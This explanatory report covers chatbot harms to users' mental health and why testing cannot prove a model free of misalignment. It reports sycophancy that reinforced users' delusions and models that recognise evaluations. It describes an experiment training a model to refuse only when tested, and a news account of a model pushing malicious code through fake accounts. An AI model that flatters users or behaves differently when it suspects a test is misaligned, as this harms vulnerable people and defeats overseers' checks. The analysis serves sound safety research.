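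Users' satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor measure of how much it benefits them. *Is it safe to talk to ChatGPT about your mental health?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, cites a figure that 92.7% of young users found a chatbot's advice helpful. Many of them were probably right. But in a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants given a flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than other participants did, and finished the trial less content with their social lives.

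### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show each of three kinds of signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. By early December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion.

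| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million users (October 2025) | Of 1.2 billion users (December 2026), if the share has not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warned that its detection method raises some false alarms. These errors matter a great deal when counting something rare. If the method wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, 800 million users would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The method must also miss people who hide their distress.

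Even a perfect count would measure distress among users, not harm caused by the chatbot. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any given week even if ChatGPT had never existed. Some of the users counted may also have asked about something else and revealed their state of mind along the way, although Windows Central's article assumed that all 560,000 had turned to the chatbot for help with their mental health.

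To estimate harm from the number of distressed users, we would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly and what happened next. OpenAI reported that a model update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses by about 65% in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance, but it did not publish the rates themselves for ordinary traffic. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent had one such conversation a week, the first case would leave 42,000 unsatisfactory conversations and the second 4,200. What counts as unsatisfactory is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

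### Surveys, forum posts and delusions

Surveys can reach people whom trials seldom include, such as those who have talked to a companion chatbot for years. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The 12% who named companionship as their main reason for using it had lower well-being than the others, especially if they used it intensively and confided in it a lot. People with few close contacts were more likely to be in that group. Yet across the whole sample, more intensive use went with higher well-being. Why people use a chatbot therefore seems to matter more than how much they use it, although unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for a companion.

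Following the same people over time helps somewhat with that problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intensive or intimate use had slightly lower well-being, a difference mostly accounted for by spending less time with people in person. But this link relies on answers from the second survey, which measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. People may have withdrawn from others because of the chatbot, or turned to the chatbot after losing touch with others. Heavy use in the first survey did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. The team also lost contact with nearly two thirds of the original sample.

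Forum posts show what users themselves consider good or bad about their chatbots. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to extract 11,245 perceived benefits and 10,852 perceived harms from 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions. The similar totals are weak evidence of the balance among users in general, most of whom never post. The differences between the roles chatbots played are more informative. Posts about artificial romantic partners often described strong attachment, while posts about chatbots that acted as coaches or guardians more often described disruption of daily life. A rule aimed only at romantic companions would not cover chatbots in these other roles.

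Most of the evidence about chatbots and delusions comes from individual cases. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her conversation logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital but relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, resuming the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots. A case report like this can establish what the chatbot wrote and when, but it cannot separate the chatbot's influence from the other causes.

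Larger collections of logs show similar behaviour in other users' chats. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' false and sometimes dangerous beliefs. Press reports such as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* add users' own accounts, and families suing chatbot companies allege that some conversations contributed to deaths. Because all of these sources start from people who came to harm, they can show how a conversation feeds a delusion, but not how many users develop one or how many of those would have fallen ill anyway.

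### Who is most at risk, and how large could the harm be?

The best-supported causal finding is that a single flattering conversation makes people surer of themselves and less willing to make peace. Over several weeks, the measured effects on loneliness and social life are small, and their direction depends on the product and on what people would otherwise be doing. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, before the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, also described the evidence on companion chatbots as mixed.

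A small average harm can hide a large harm to a few people, as it did when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users. The surveys and case reports suggest that the people most at risk are those prone to psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and those with few close contacts who use a chatbot intensively for company. But the milder effects of flattery are more widespread. Ibrahim and colleagues found they were no stronger in people with weak social ties, and Cheng and colleagues found them across ages and personalities. Protecting only a vulnerable minority would leave everyone else exposed to them.

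The evidence is harder to apply to children and to newer models. The large trials recruited adults, but many of the new laws protect children, who may react differently. Much of the experimental work used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. Its successors may flatter less, or flatter in ways these experiments did not measure.

The rarest harms are the hardest to estimate. Suppose a chatbot sets off a psychotic or suicidal crisis in one user in 100,000 each year. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 12,000 crises a year, but researchers would have to run a trial with 1,364 participants for about 73 years before they could expect to see one. The trial would be just as likely to miss the benefit if a chatbot prevented crises at the same rate. Both may be happening, and lawmakers have to act without knowing which is more common.

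## Why can no amount of testing prove a chatbot free of misalignment?

Rare harms are hard to find by testing a chatbot, just as they are by studying its users. A company can run far more test conversations than a university study can recruit participants, and it can run them before release, when a fault hurts nobody. But each test shows only what the chatbot did in one conversation, and to declare the chatbot free of misalignment, the company must also judge all the conversations it did not run. That judgment can be wrong if the tests were too few, if they were unlike real use, or if a misaligned chatbot would have passed them too. The usual training methods also make bad replies unlikely but not impossible.

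### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a chatbot does a specified harmful thing, such as encouraging a user's delusion, in a share p of its conversations, called its failure rate. If a tester picks real conversations independently and at random, each one shows no failure with probability 1 − p, and the probability that n of them all show no failure is (1 − p)^n.

After n clean tests, the tester wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

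(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot passes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use the same "rule of three" when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect.

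Even a low bound can still allow many failures when multiplied by the number of conversations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models receive billions of queries a day, so a billion conversations is a reasonable round number.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows in a billion conversations |
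|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column shows the number of daily failures that the tests cannot rule out, not a forecast. A chatbot that passes 100,000 tests without a failure may still fail 30,000 times a day, or never.

Even this bound depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet. If the graders notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 100,000 tests are minor variations on 200 scenarios, and the chatbot treats all variations of a scenario alike, the tester has in effect run 200 tests, and the bound is 1.5%. A company that fixes each failure and repeats the same tests can no longer treat them as a random sample, since it has fitted the chatbot to them. The bound is also weaker for any subgroup. If 2% of the test conversations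 involve emotionally dependent users, the tester has only 2,000 such conversations and can say only that the chatbot fails in less than 0.15% of them.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and give a harmful answer the next time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When they took only each model's most predictable answer to each request, four of the five gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests. When they took 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, to 18%.

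These figures depend on the software that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the software's errors were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the failures may be errors by the software.

Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour. Most queries had a tiny probability, but a few had a much larger one, and those few often account for much of the risk after release. The researchers fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a test set to estimate how the highest probability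 rises as the number of queries grows.

Under their formula, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A company could make this forecast from 1,000 test queries without seeing a single failure.

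Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking. They used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the company false confidence.

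The method worked over up to three orders of magnitude. Starting from 1,000 test queries, that reaches a million, a thousand times short of a billion. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to extend further, but checking this would require generating millions to billions of queries. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and did not examine what happens when users' behavior changes. They did not test the method on flattery.

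Angell and colleagues did include sycophancy. They altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved often, collected its bad answers, and calculated how likely the original model was to write each one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's failure rate is about 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But the tester needs access to the inside of the model, which someone who can only chat with it lacks.

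Such methods may eventually give good estimates of very small failure rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. An estimated failure rate of one in a billion would be excellent news about a chatbot, but the estimate could be wrong, and even if it were right, the rate would not be zero.

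### Tests that differ from real conversations

Nobody knows how to pick future conversations at random for testing. If testers could, the huge number of possible conversations would not be an obstacle in itself. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people can describe a country of 100 million, and the rule of three likewise does not require more test conversations as the number of possible conversations grows.

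A chatbot can have far more conversations than any company could test. If a user could say only ten meaningfully different things at each turn, there would be 10²⁰ possible conversations after 20 turns. A company that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to test them all. Memory multiplies the possibilities, since what a user confided in March can change the chatbot's answer in June. A typical test set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues.

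A company could instead replay conversations from its own records. But the users in those records were responding to an older chatbot, so once the new one gives a different answer, the rest of the conversation no longer fits. Simulated users can respond to the new answers, but *PRISM-X* found that they differ from real people. A trial release to a few real users avoids both problems, but it only shows how people use the chatbot during the trial, not how they will use it after a year of growing attached to it.

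A small gap between tests and real use can invalidate the statistical bound. Imagine that 1% of real conversations come late at night from users who have confided in the chatbot for months, and that the chatbot fails in 1% of those. The 100,000 test conversations include none like these, so the chatbot passes them all. The company calculates that a billion conversations a day will contain at most 30,000 failures. The real number is 100,000, because the calculation holds only for conversations like the ones the company tested.

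Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test of one wording may therefore be poor evidence of how the model will respond to another.

So a chatbot's failure rate depends on who uses it and what they say. For *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from a precisely defined random process and estimated how often 12 models would give extremely long answers and how often ten of them would repeat themselves excessively. The estimates varied substantially with the process used to generate the prompts, so the researchers present them as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in real use.

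### Good and bad chatbots with the same results

Even if a company could test every kind of conversation its users have today, it would still have to assume that the chatbot will keep behaving the same way. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argued in January 2025 that no evidence can justify this assumption. His Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Until that moment, any evidence that fits one rule also fits the other.

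That date has passed, but we can always choose a later one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with the invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

Arvan is right that test results are logically compatible with later misbehaviour. But he also argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely many misaligned rules fit any body of evidence. That does not follow, because infinitely many harmless rules fit the evidence too, such as "tell the truth, and switch to British spelling next March". Counting rules in this way would also make it almost certain that gravity will stop working, since it could do so in any future year. The probability of misalignment depends on how likely training is to produce each rule.

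A participant in *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, accepts the comparison with gravity but argues that people can usually assume nature follows the simpler rule, whereas training can have complicated side effects that nobody intended. This is a fair point, since the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out susceptible users. But they learned to do so because it earned more approval. It is harder to see why training would produce a chatbot that starts lying at a particular midnight.

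Testers can also check some suspected triggers directly. If the suspected trigger is a date, a tester can give the model a false one, because a language model has no clock and gets the date from the text it receives. But each check covers only a trigger that somebody has thought of.

### A theorem about tests that a model can recognise

Santos-Grueiro (2026) states this problem as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The theorem concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model counts as evaluation-aware in the theorem if its behaviour depends on some clue, such as the format of a prompt, that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, even if the model has nothing like a conscious suspicion.

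In the theorem, a history is a sequence of inputs and replies. A test, E, lets the tester observe a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis, θ, gives the probability of each reply given any possible history, including those outside the test, and any clue, z. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if they assign the same probability to every possible set of test results. The tester can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

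Santos-Grueiro then makes three assumptions:

- The tester sees behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include ones in which behaviour depends on the clue.
- At least two different hypotheses agree on everything in H_E and disagree somewhere outside it.

Under these assumptions, no test that observes only H_E can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's replies, averaged over the clues that the test might contain. The system's replies in the test are the same under both hypotheses, so every transcript is equally probable under each, and no result can favour one over the other, even if the test is repeated.

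The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption. If two systems agree throughout the test and differ elsewhere, it is hardly surprising that the test cannot tell them apart. The theorem does not show that a given chatbot has hidden misalignment or how likely that is, and Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that compliance in tests is not proof of deception.

To show that a real model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to answer every prompt with a label meaning "refuse" when hidden instructions said it was being evaluated, and to answer the same prompts with a label meaning "comply" when the instructions were for ordinary use. It chose the right label every time on new prompts in both settings. A tester who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen only "refuse" labels.

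The switch was fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). In about two thirds of cases it gave neither label, and it almost never chose "comply", even when the reworded instructions described ordinary use. A tester who tried several wordings would quickly have noticed something odd. The experiment also deliberately trained the switch into the model and used two labels instead of real conversation, so it proves that such a switch can exist, but not that ordinary training creates one.

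A simulation in the same paper shows how large the hidden difference can be. Two software agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One always avoided lava, and the other took shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. In the test layouts, guardrails always marked the bridge, and over 100,000 attempts each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts where the guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

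The paper also gives a more hopeful result. The less a model can learn about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of behaviour, such as flattery. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test. If tests and real use look exactly alike, I is zero and behaviour cannot differ. But the bound weakens quickly as I rises. With I at 0.005, on a scale where about 0.69 means the input fully reveals whether the model is in a test, the failure rate in real use could be up to ten percentage points higher than in the tests. To guarantee a difference below one in 100,000, I would have to be under 0.00000000005. Making tests more realistic helps, but no company could plausibly show that its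 tests were that realistic.

### Why training and filters leave a remainder

Testing cannot exclude bad behaviour, and the common training methods cannot guarantee its complete removal. In theory, training on human feedback multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), as in the restaurant example. This multiplier can be tiny, but it is never zero, so an answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards.

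In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call such training support-preserving. The support is the set of answers with a probability above zero. Their proof adds up the probabilities of all the harmful answers after training. Each is the answer's earlier probability multiplied by a positive number, so if the total was positive before training, it is still positive afterward.

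The proof does not establish how large the remaining probability of a harmful answer is, which is what matters in practice. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations, and that this answer's reward is lower than the others' by 1. At a training pressure of 10, its probability falls to about one in 22 million, which would still mean about 45 failures a day in a billion daily conversations. With more pressure, failures could fall below one a century. A company can also program the chatbot never to choose very unlikely words. This removes some answers altogether, and the theorem does not apply to that step. But an answer that is very unlikely after one prompt may be quite likely after another.

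An earlier theorem, from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), explains how a prompt can have that effect. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which has a small weight, α. It assumes that the weights shift with each sentence of the prompt towards whichever part was more likely to produce the text so far. If α is one in a million and each sentence is ten times likelier to come from the bad part, six sentences bring the odds to about even, and a seventh makes them ten to one in favour of the bad part. A long enough prompt of this kind can make the bad part dominate however small α is.

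This depends heavily on the mixture assumption. If a model misbehaved at random one time in a million regardless of its prompt, no prompt could raise that chance. Wolf and colleagues found some support for their account in experiments on LLaMA models, which are now old. They had deliberate attackers in mind. A user who writes page after page about a delusion might have the same effect without meaning to, but the theorem does not establish that.

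Filters can catch some of the harmful answers that a model still gives after training. Dutt and colleagues tested several kinds of filter on a range of models, using prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The simplest filter generated several answers and passed on the one that looked least risky. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% with one generated answer to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%.

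Dutt and colleagues interpret these figures as a floor that filters cannot get below. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that filters help. The larger model's rate was still falling at the highest number of attempts, and harmful answers were identified by a keyword rule, not a person. Since the prompts were designed to cause trouble, the percentages are also weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The paper's mathematical argument uses a standard assumption from cryptography to construct a case in which no fast filter can recognise the harmful answers, but nobody has shown that flattery is hidden in this way. A filter could also remove every harmful answer by replacing all answers with an apology, so the difficulty is removing the harm while keeping the chatbot useful.

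### Why people trust bridges and drugs anyway

Nobody can prove from past traffic that a bridge will stand tomorrow. If society required that kind of proof, it would have no bridges, medicines or aircraft. So the impossibility of proof is not by itself a reason to treat chatbots differently. Whether to do so depends on what else people know besides the test results.

Engineers understand the forces on a bridge and build in a margin, and a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Chatbots offer no such guarantee, because a chatbot that handled one conversation well may still fail in another that seems milder.

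Drugs are a closer comparison, since researchers often cannot predict a rare side effect from a drug's chemistry. They accept that trials leave some risk undetected and try to measure it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply when a company reports that its tests found no misalignment. Unlike a pill, though, a chatbot may behave differently because it is being tested.

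Computer chips show that engineers can sometimes do better than testing. According to the LessWrong discussion, Intel spent $475 million on a recall in 1994 because its Pentium chip made division errors. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design meets its specification. But division has an exact specification, and engineers design the circuit that performs it. For a chatbot, no one has an exact specification of undue flattery, and training produces the network's connections without anyone designing them one by one.

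Evidence from inside the model may still reduce the uncertainty that testing leaves. Two systems that give the same answers in a test may reach them by different internal steps, and Santos-Grueiro argues that examining those steps could tell the systems apart. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that the field's methods can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss, but acknowledges that they are hard to scale up and that a network's internal features may not match human concepts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that the field will succeed, and Arvan says that interpretability faces the same problem as testing, because researchers can only ever observe a few of the situations a model might meet.

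Arvan's objection is weaker against evidence from inside the model than against ordinary tests. The developer has all the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and a rule to start lying next year would have to be somewhere in them today. Researchers don't know how to find it, which is a serious obstacle but might not be permanent. For now, internal evidence can make a tester more confident but cannot prove that the model is free of misalignment.

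Clean tests are worth having in the meantime. A chatbot that failed once in 1,000 conversations would have about a 4 in 10⁴⁴ chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row. As long as the tests resemble real use, such a record therefore rules out that failure rate, which would mean a million failures a day in a billion daily conversations. Tests also find particular faults that a company can fix, and a single failure proves that a fault exists.

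No number of tests can justify the claim that a chatbot never fails. After 100,000 tests with no failures, a company can say with 95% confidence only that the chatbot fails in fewer than 3 in 100,000 conversations of the kind tested, counting only failures that the graders can recognise. More tests would lower that limit, and better tests would cover more kinds of conversation and failure.

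## What have tests missed in practice?

Companies have also missed failures common enough for ordinary tests to find. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025 had done well in most pre-release checks. Other problems have appeared only in long conversations. Newer models also often detect that they are probably being tested, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

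### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Just after withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and so made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". On May 2, it published a longer account of how the update had got through review.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One was the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

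Before release, OpenAI used four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no problem |
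| Live comparison with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

The live comparison was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. If users give flattery a thumbs up during training, they will probably do so again in the test. Including more people in the comparison would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

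The expert testers came closer to catching the problem, but OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require new versions to take a sycophancy test before release. It therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It relied on the results, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

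The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so although OpenAI acted fairly quickly, many people were exposed to the faulty version for several days.

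A dedicated sycophancy test would probably have caught the fault, because the flattery was widespread and two days of ordinary use revealed it. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, by contrast, singled out a few susceptible users. But a test would have prevented the release only if OpenAI had let a bad result stop it. The company already had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. After the episode, it said it would add sycophancy tests and hold back updates over such behaviour, even when live comparisons looked good.

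That remedy works for a problem somebody has already identified. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI staff later saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on it, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its Claude Mythos 5 model later showed more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had indicated. Both cases involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots misbehave. But they show that two of the best-equipped developers still discover some faults only once a model is in use.

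### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the company said, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

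Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because they contain more replies. If each reply has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies has a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 300 replies has a 3% chance. If the chance per reply also rises as the conversation goes on, the total risk grows faster. A company that tests only short exchanges will miss both effects, and the people who talk to a chatbot for hours often rely on it most.

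The same post described a subtler problem, in which a user enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock because they realised, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, treat the claim as play and reinforce it by asking curious questions. The user has not asked for anything forbidden and each reply might look harmless, so a test that scores replies one at a time could easily pass them all. OpenAI said it was working on an update that would tell the user that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest.

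Better tests can catch much of this. A company can write long test conversations, or have a second model play a distressed user for hundreds of messages, and then grade the whole exchange. This costs more than testing single questions, and simulated users differ from real ones, but it is feasible. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, nine months after the first post, when it announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The changes are meant to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually from subtle cues.

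### What an audit of real conversations found

Outside researchers have usually tested chatbots with scripted messages, such as a single statement of suicidal intent. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines about 47,000 turns of conversation between real people and three chatbots. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 145 of the transcripts, not counting very short ones and pure role-play, which the researchers removed. The other 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks with a chatbot that was based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions.

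A language model labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, such as inner distress or a strongly held belief, and each reply by type, such as advice, comfort or agreement. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain observed choices, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each kind of message.

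When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30) to offer practical help. Replika tended to ask questions and stay on the subject, while Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its users talk to many different characters. The three groups of users also differed, which may explain some of the contrast.

More worryingly, GPT-4.1's behavior changed over the four weeks in ways that a single-session test would have missed. It asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress was internal, it also became more likely to set a boundary or refer the user elsewhere than to challenge what they said. In a more tentative comparison, it asked fewer questions of users who had scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness.

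It is less clear whether the drift did any harm. Chu and colleagues recorded the type of each reply but not its quality, and a referral to a counsellor can be the best reply available. The labelling model also identified only about a third of the replies that challenged, refused or referred users, but it identified questions fairly well, so the finding about referrals is less secure than the one about questions. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 with minimal instructions, is also not the same product as ChatGPT.

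Still, four weeks is longer than most pre-release tests could reasonably last, and some attachments take much longer to form. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. If the company had followed test users for six months before each update, it would have been studying a version it already planned to replace. Better test design cannot solve this, because harms that build up over six months take that long to observe. Simulated users can get through six months of messages in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether they grow attached as people do.

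### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness can undermine even a long, realistic test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. More recent measurements suggest that suspicion of being tested is now routine in some models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not measure how often the model answered that question correctly or acted on its answer. Interpreting it would also require the matching figure for ordinary use, because if the model raised the question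 just as often there, doing so would not help it distinguish tests from real conversations.

Anthropic has published a measure closer to behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. This is a good objection, since a model might have become more careful in those transcripts, or it might have taken the scenario less seriously because nobody real could get hurt.

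An example shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a chatbot flatters users harmfully in 1% of its test conversations, and behaves perfectly in 43% of them because it recognises the test. All the failures then come from the other 57%, where the failure rate is about 1.75%. If those conversations are typical of real use, the test understates the true rate by less than half. But scenarios written to provoke bad behaviour may also be the easiest to recognise. The test could then miss most of the failures, and the true rate could be many times higher.

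Models that know they are being tested do not always score better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially worsened them. The gap between tests and real situations was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which suggests that some of them failed because they misunderstood what the testers wanted.

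These models were working as agents, not companions, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. But it suggests that the simple worry, that models behave well whenever they suspect a test, is incomplete. A good score may reflect good habits or a correct guess about what the testers wanted. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better after Mythos 5 misbehaved during an AISI evaluation, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether to credit improved training or awareness of being tested.

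To settle that dispute, testers would have to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, or find out what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test. More tests of the same sort would not settle it.

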